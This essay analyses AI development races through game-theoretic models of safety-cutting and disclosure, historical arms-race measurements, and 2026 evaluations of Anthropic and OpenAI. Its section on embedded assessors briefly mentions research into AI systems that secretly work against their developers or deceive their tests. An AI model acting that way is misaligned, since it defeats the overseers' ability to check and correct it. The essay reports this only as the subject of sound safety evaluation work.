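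Luck makes evenly matched racers more careful. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε × m/4. Balancing this gain against the lost safety, as before, gives a safety level of 2 / (enmity × m). With an enmity of 0.5, the racers choose a safety level of 0.8 if m is 5, but only 0.2 if m is 20 and luck matters less.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when both racers know the gap between them and enmity is 0.5.

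| Capability gap | m = 5 | m = 20 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 79% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 16% | 0% |

In every column, racers take fewer risks when they learn that the gap is wide and more when they learn that it is narrow. The difference between the two cases is 15 percentage points when luck matters a lot and 100 points when it doesn't matter at all.

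To find out which effect is stronger overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all the capabilities the racers might have. In their main example, enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44. They plot the results as curves, and solving their equations gives approximately these risks:

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
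| 12 | 13% | 48% | 53% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. As luck becomes more important, racers that know they are evenly matched soon see that taking risks gains them little. Racers that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because the weak ones still expect a stronger rival and keep taking risks to beat it.

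In this example, publicity lowers the risk more at low decisiveness than it raises it at high decisiveness. With no luck at all, publicity has no effect on the risk, because private and public information are equally risky in the original model for the numbers used here. With other numbers, publicity can do much more harm. When enmity is 1, µ is 4 and there is no luck, it nearly triples the risk, from 8 to 23 percent.

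Both models can also understate the danger, because in them only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Each racer then has less control over the total risk, so it gains less from its own caution. If both racers' safety counts equally, the risk in the main example with no information and no luck rises from 20 to 56 percent.

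Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. They therefore see a case for openness early on and secrecy later. The self-improvement threshold probably strengthens this pattern, because the developer that crosses it first may turn a small lead into a large one.

But a policy of early openness and later secrecy would be hard to carry out. Rivals can't unlearn what they know about each other, and a developer that suddenly stopped publishing would give them reason to think the race had entered its last stage. Developers may also disagree about how decisive the race is. The model assumes that everyone knows m, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a racer might cut safety merely because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress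 could make a race more dangerous for a similar reason.

### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

Racers in these models choose a safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does next. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research steadily raises the highest capability that firms can develop without danger, called the safe level here. The firms risk disaster only while the more advanced one is above the safe level, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Both firms always know the safe level.

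A racing firm always develops at full speed. Firms that pace together move at the speed of safety research, g, a fraction of full speed. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If the hazard λ is the same everywhere above the safe level, the outcome depends on two cutoffs.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that are level can't keep pacing, because the extra growth from racing together is worth more than the danger.
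- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leader would rather slow to the speed of safety research for a while, even if its rival kept racing.

Suppose α is 50 percent a year, β is 25 percent and safety research moves at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 0.125 and 0.25 a year. With a hazard of 0.2 and a discount rate of 30 percent, pacing together is worth 5.7 years of current profit to each firm, compared with 4 for racing together. Even so, both firms race if each expects the other to.

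Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If the research moved at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.05 and 0.10, and a hazard of 0.2 would then rule out constant racing.

The firms in this version see each other's capabilities immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag, L, between developing a model internally and releasing it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. With a one-year lag and safety research at half speed, the lead is half a year of full-speed progress. The rival can punish the cheater by racing from then on, but it can't erase the lead.

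With the numbers above, the longest lag at which the firms can keep pacing depends on the hazard:

| Hazard above the safe level, per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| Above 0.25 | pacing can hold at any lag |

A few months of secrecy therefore matter only if the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Developers can shorten the period of secrecy by letting outside evaluators such as METR follow their internal models, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But racing together remains an equilibrium however long the secrecy lasts, so greater openness makes a slower pace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

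This result is more favourable to fast news than the one in *Racing to Ruin*, where learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make it harder for both firms to stop. In that model, a firm that stops can't start again and may face a rival that will never stop. In the newer model, a firm that slows down can speed up again as soon as it learns that its rival has cheated.

The newer model may also understate the danger of hidden systems. It assumes that an AI system poses no danger until its release, but recursive self-improvement would begin with systems that are still internal. During a lag, the danger would then grow unseen along with the lead, and a disaster could happen before the punishment.

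### Three kinds of disclosure

It would be a mistake to draw one conclusion about "transparency" from these models, because they concern different facts.

| What racers learn | Where the models address it | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Where rivals stand | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | Calms racers that are far apart and inflames those that are close |
| Whether a rival has slowed or stopped | *Racing to Ruin*; *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Usually supports restraint, though faster news can undermine one way of stopping |
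| Where the threshold lies | None of them | Depends on whether racers want to cross it |

In practice, a single report could reveal all three. Suppose an evaluator publishes a developer's research speed every three months, along with how much of that speed comes from AI. Rivals would learn how far ahead the developer is and whether it has kept a promise to slow down. They would also get evidence about how strongly AI progress feeds on itself, and therefore about how near the threshold is.

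An evaluator can disclose some information about a developer without disclosing the rest. To enforce a pause, for example, it could confirm that the developer has stopped a training run but keep the model's scores private. The developer's rivals would then know that they could safely stop too, but they wouldn't learn that they were only a month behind.

### If a public reading said "far" or "near"

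None of these race models includes a public signal about where the threshold lies. The climate experiments with warnings came closer, but they offered players no prize for reaching the threshold.

If racers regard crossing as a disaster, a "near" reading raises the hazard they see in the next step and a "far" reading lowers it. The pacing model can give a rough idea of how they would respond. With the numbers above, if the hazard above the safe level is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 a year and nobody knows which, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Once a reading settles the question, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium if the hazard is 0.3 ("near"), and pacing fails if it is 0.1 ("far").

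Suppose the firms then pace after "near" and race after "far". Racing at the lower hazard has about a 10 percent chance of disaster in the first year, so the average over both readings is about 5 percent. Without a reading, the chance is 18 percent if the firms race and zero if they pace. Publishing the reading therefore lowers the risk if the firms would otherwise have raced, and raises it if shared ignorance would have kept them pacing.

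A "far" reading also goes out of date sooner if racers speed up in response to it. If the threshold is known to be at least twenty steps away, a racer that takes one step a month has twenty months before it needs another reading. If it doubles its speed, it has only ten.

If racers regard crossing as a prize they can control, a "near" reading encourages them to sprint and cut safety, as a near finish does in the model of Han and colleagues. A near finish also makes the race more decisive, because it leaves less time for a lucky breakthrough to overturn a lead. Suppose this raises m from 5 to 20. In the earlier table with an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster then rises from 20 to 79 percent for racers with a gap of 0.05, but only from 5 to 16 percent for racers with a gap of 0.5. A "near" reading is therefore most dangerous when racers also know they are close together.

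A "far" reading would have the opposite effect on these racers, lowering the value of a sprint and giving an agreement more time to benefit them. That would be a good time to publish each racer's position, since luck could still change the order and a narrow gap would cause less alarm. Inspections could also be set up then, before any racer had much to gain by refusing them.

Real races probably include both cautious and confident developers, since developers may disagree about their chance of controlling AI that has passed the threshold of runaway self-improvement. If a measurement indicated that the threshold was near, a cautious developer that wanted to slow down would have to consider that a more confident rival might be speeding up.

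A finding that runaway self-improvement is near would therefore do more good if it came with evidence about how hard the process would be to control, and if developers could already verify each other's slowdowns. The confident developer might come to share the cautious one's view after seeing that evidence. But even two cautious developers could each race for fear that the other would, if neither could verify that the other had slowed down.

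An evaluator would have to commit to a rule for publishing its readings before it knew what they would be. If it normally published "far" readings and withheld "near" ones, racers would soon learn to treat its silence as a warning. They would still get the alarming news, but without the evidence behind it or any plan for responding.

The evaluator could also be wrong, since even METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed was imprecise. A mistaken reading of "near" could start a sprint among racers that want the prize, and a mistaken reading of "far" could persuade cautious racers to stop pacing. The evaluator should publish the range of readings it considers plausible along with its best guess, so that racers can judge how likely either mistake is.

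## What happened when races were measured

Racers have sometimes learned where they stood during a race. In late 1944 the Allies discovered that Germany was far from having an atomic bomb. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than forecasters had feared. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Other things were changing too in all three cases, so the measurements did not necessarily cause what followed.

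### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists in the United States feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

The American fear of a German bomb was reasonable, but it was out of date before the Americans had spent much money. In *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the historian Mark Walker writes that the German army decided early in 1942 that nuclear weapons would not affect the outcome of the war. The United States set up the Manhattan Project later that year, so for most of the race it was the only serious competitor. The German scientists misjudged their position too. In August 1945, hidden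 British microphones recorded their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima.

The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for evidence of a German bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not get one in time to use it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof. In April 1945, after Alsos had seized most of Germany's uranium ore, he wrote to the army's chief of staff that the seizure seemed to rule out a German bomb.

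The Manhattan Project continued at full speed after Germany surrendered. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the staff had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after the surrender.

The patent-race models would predict that the project would continue, but not that it would hurry. In the earlier example with running costs, when a firm loses its only rival, the value of its slow programme rises from 32 to 53 and that of its fast programme from 30 to 42. Both programmes become more valuable, so the firm has more reason to continue, but the slow one gains more, so the firm has less reason to rush.

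Historians have several explanations for the hurry. The war with Japan is the most convincing, because Japan was already the likely target. Groves's committee discussed bombing the Japanese fleet in May 1943. In September 1944, two months before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan "after mature consideration".

Another explanation is rivalry with the Soviet Union. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since his first weeks in charge. This is weaker evidence, because he was speaking at the height of the Cold War and had reason to present himself as farsighted. Money also mattered. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed.

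Few people on the project learned what Alsos had found. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after hearing, near the end of 1944, that Germany had given up on building a bomb. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled why colleagues stayed. Some were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Although the German threat had been enough to start the project, by 1944 people had several other reasons to finish it.

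### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Americans worried that it would soon have a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged, in a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet Union could have 500 by 1962 at the latest if its industry tried to build them that fast. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

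John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark.

Photographs from the new Corona satellites largely settled the matter. An estimate in June 1961 had put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. The revised estimate of 21 September put it at 10 to 25. Air Force intelligence dissented, but its own figure was only about 50.

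The United States kept building missiles anyway. By 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The September estimate can't have started this build-up, because Kennedy had already asked Congress in March for more missile submarines and more capacity to make Minuteman ICBMs. The question is why the good news did not stop it.

One answer is domestic politics. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the political scientist Desmond Ball attributes the size of the missile force largely to Kennedy's campaign promises to expand it and to bargaining between the administration, the military and Congress. Air Force leaders wanted several thousand missiles.

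McNamara gave another answer in a 1967 speech. He said the United States had not known how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so it had prepared for a larger force than the one that appeared. The September 1961 estimate itself predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and the Air Force predicted about 250. Satellites could count the missiles in the field, but planners had to order weapons years in advance. The Berlin Wall had also gone up that summer, and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing on 1 September.

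McNamara had an obvious interest in blaming uncertainty instead of politics. But the two explanations could both be true, because uncertainty about the future gave advocates of a larger force an argument. The satellite evidence may also have helped McNamara resist the Air Force's largest requests, which would mean that measurement limited the build-up without stopping it.

The government also used the finding to pressure the Soviet Union. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviets could do by striking first. The government meant the speech to strengthen its position over Berlin, and Khrushchev learned from it that his bluff had failed.

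Seven months later, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He may have wanted to make up cheaply for the weakness that Gilpatric had exposed. But he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he already knew how few ICBMs he had. The timing fits the idea that publicity led the weaker side to gamble, but doesn't prove it.

Satellites helped restrain the arms race more once both sides wanted limits. The 1972 arms agreements relied on each side's ability to count the other's launchers from space.

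### The calls to slow down in 2026

The American government had to spy on its rivals to measure their progress. In 2026, during a public argument about whether the AI industry should slow down, Anthropic invited an outside organisation to measure Anthropic's progress.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said in June it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He also proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and suggested METR as one.

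OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, or those states would overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed his warnings about Chinese AI as "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

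As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic also had to explain itself to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a promise to accept embedded evaluators whatever rivals do, but to slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He says that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

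A company can, without contradicting itself, want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, as in the trust dilemma described earlier. But a single unwilling rival can then keep all the companies that take this position racing.

### The redacted assessment

METR had started work at Anthropic a month before Amodei's essay appeared, so its assessment did not result from the essay. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

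METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could freely share its main conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind the conclusions. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore learned how fast Anthropic was moving but did not see the evidence that bore most directly on how long the acceleration could last.

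In his statement, which Chan and Huamani reproduce, McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

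The roadmap argument is plausible, because rivals who know which uses of AI bring the largest gains can copy them without repeating the failed experiments. However, rivals could already learn from the published headline result that such gains were possible, and in Choi's model that can be enough to make a discouraged rival work harder. Hiding the details also protects Anthropic's profits, so outsiders can't tell how much safety concerns influenced the decision to hide them.

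Critics object that the public can't check the result. Salvaggio complains that METR does not say what kinds of tests produced the scores, and he points out that the report appeared shortly before a share sale in which Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR itself said the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

The redactions have already made one dispute hard to settle. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he thinks the published scores imply progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion. According to Rodriguez, METR says the redacted evidence made it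 take the doubling more seriously.

How much that should persuade readers depends on how much they trust METR's reading of the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks Ord's figure and METR's are equally likely to be right, and that METR would find the hidden evidence supportive 90 percent of the time if its own figure were right. If METR would find it supportive only 30 percent of the time if Ord's figure were right, the reader's confidence in METR's figure should rise from 50 to 75 percent. If METR would find it supportive 60 percent of the time in that case, the reader's confidence should rise only to 60 percent. If readers could see the evidence, they could judge for themselves how well it supported each figure. They might still disagree, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

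Salvaggio says that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic commissioned the report. Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The suspicion that Anthropic wanted an exciting result for investors also fits poorly with Anthropic's August risk report, which METR criticised for understating the acceleration.

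### Who reacted to the November report

The clearest effect was on the forecasts of AI safety researchers, some of whom said the report had changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong, and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

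People who had already expected a large acceleration learned less. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research five days after METR's report, and later in November it announced the delay to its next model. The report may have made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying that it was below the threshold. But the order of events does not show that the report changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had the underlying data all along, and before METR published, it had warned investors that it might be about to reach the threshold.

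Among rivals, OpenAI took the most visible step. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it presented as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised embedded evaluators in September. OpenAI would therefore probably have done something similar without the report, and a company can let assessors in without slowing down.

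Investors had other worries. Expectations of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to around $1.3 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, which attributes the fall to slower sales growth. Revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter and 45 percent in the third. Open models, which anyone can download, were only about four months behind on average. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old, so a long pause would be expensive. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its gains compared with less constrained competitors. An investor might even welcome a finding that Anthropic was speeding up, but the valuation reflects too many concerns to show such a reaction.

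The objections from Washington and Beijing were replies to the September call for a slowdown, not to METR's findings, but they suggest how each government might receive such a finding. An American official who opposes a slowdown could read the doubling as proof that the United States is winning. A Chinese official could read the finding as a reason to catch up, or as another attempt to justify restrictions on China.

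Better measurements might not settle the American debate over slowing down. Zilan Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up. When people in Washington told her that a larger lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, she asked how large it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that anxiety is more of an obstacle than a lack of measurements. McNamara's planners had a similar problem in 1961, when they knew they were ahead but not how large a lead was enough.

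### What embedded assessors may publish

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but judges that the first agreements fall short of that promise.

The non-profit research lab Transluce is to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, checking how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

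- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI pays for computing power but does not pay Transluce.
- Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce may study at least one internal model but may not publish results about models that OpenAI has not released.
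- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

The rule about internal models would seriously limit a study of self-improvement. Under Transluce's terms, METR could not have published the scores of the unreleased Anthropic models that raised its estimate.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

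That right keeps readers from mistaking a heavily edited report for a complete one, but it can't replace the missing evidence, as the dispute over METR's report showed.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the research company Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. All four assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so none is designed to measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. A rival that wanted to know whether OpenAI was nearing the self-improvement threshold would learn little from them.

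OpenAI has released other information about its speed. It had already published the records of real research tasks that Naam used, and in November it added data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Mowshowitz calls the release an excellent sign. Outsiders could use this kind of data to look for an acceleration without depending on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, but they couldn't tell from it how much of the progress came from AI.

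### Making disclosure compulsory

All of these disclosures depend on a developer's consent. If safety standards became mandatory, as OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested, they could also require every leading developer to report how much AI speeds up its research. No company would then have to reveal its position while its rivals kept theirs secret. If they all used the same method, their figures would also be comparable.

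A public version of the rule would still have McCandlish's roadmap problem, and for every developer at once. It could also show racers that they are nearly tied, which is when publicity does the most harm in the models of Armstrong and colleagues.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators could then read the unredacted evidence without publishing it. They could ask METR why it believed the doubling was real, and test Anthropic's claim that the details would help its rivals.

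But a confidential reading would not necessarily calm the public. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but he was unwilling to reveal that evidence and so could not use it to answer Kennedy's claims in the 1960 campaign. A government that learned in confidence that a rival was far behind could face the same difficulty, and one that learned the opposite might speed up without telling anyone why.
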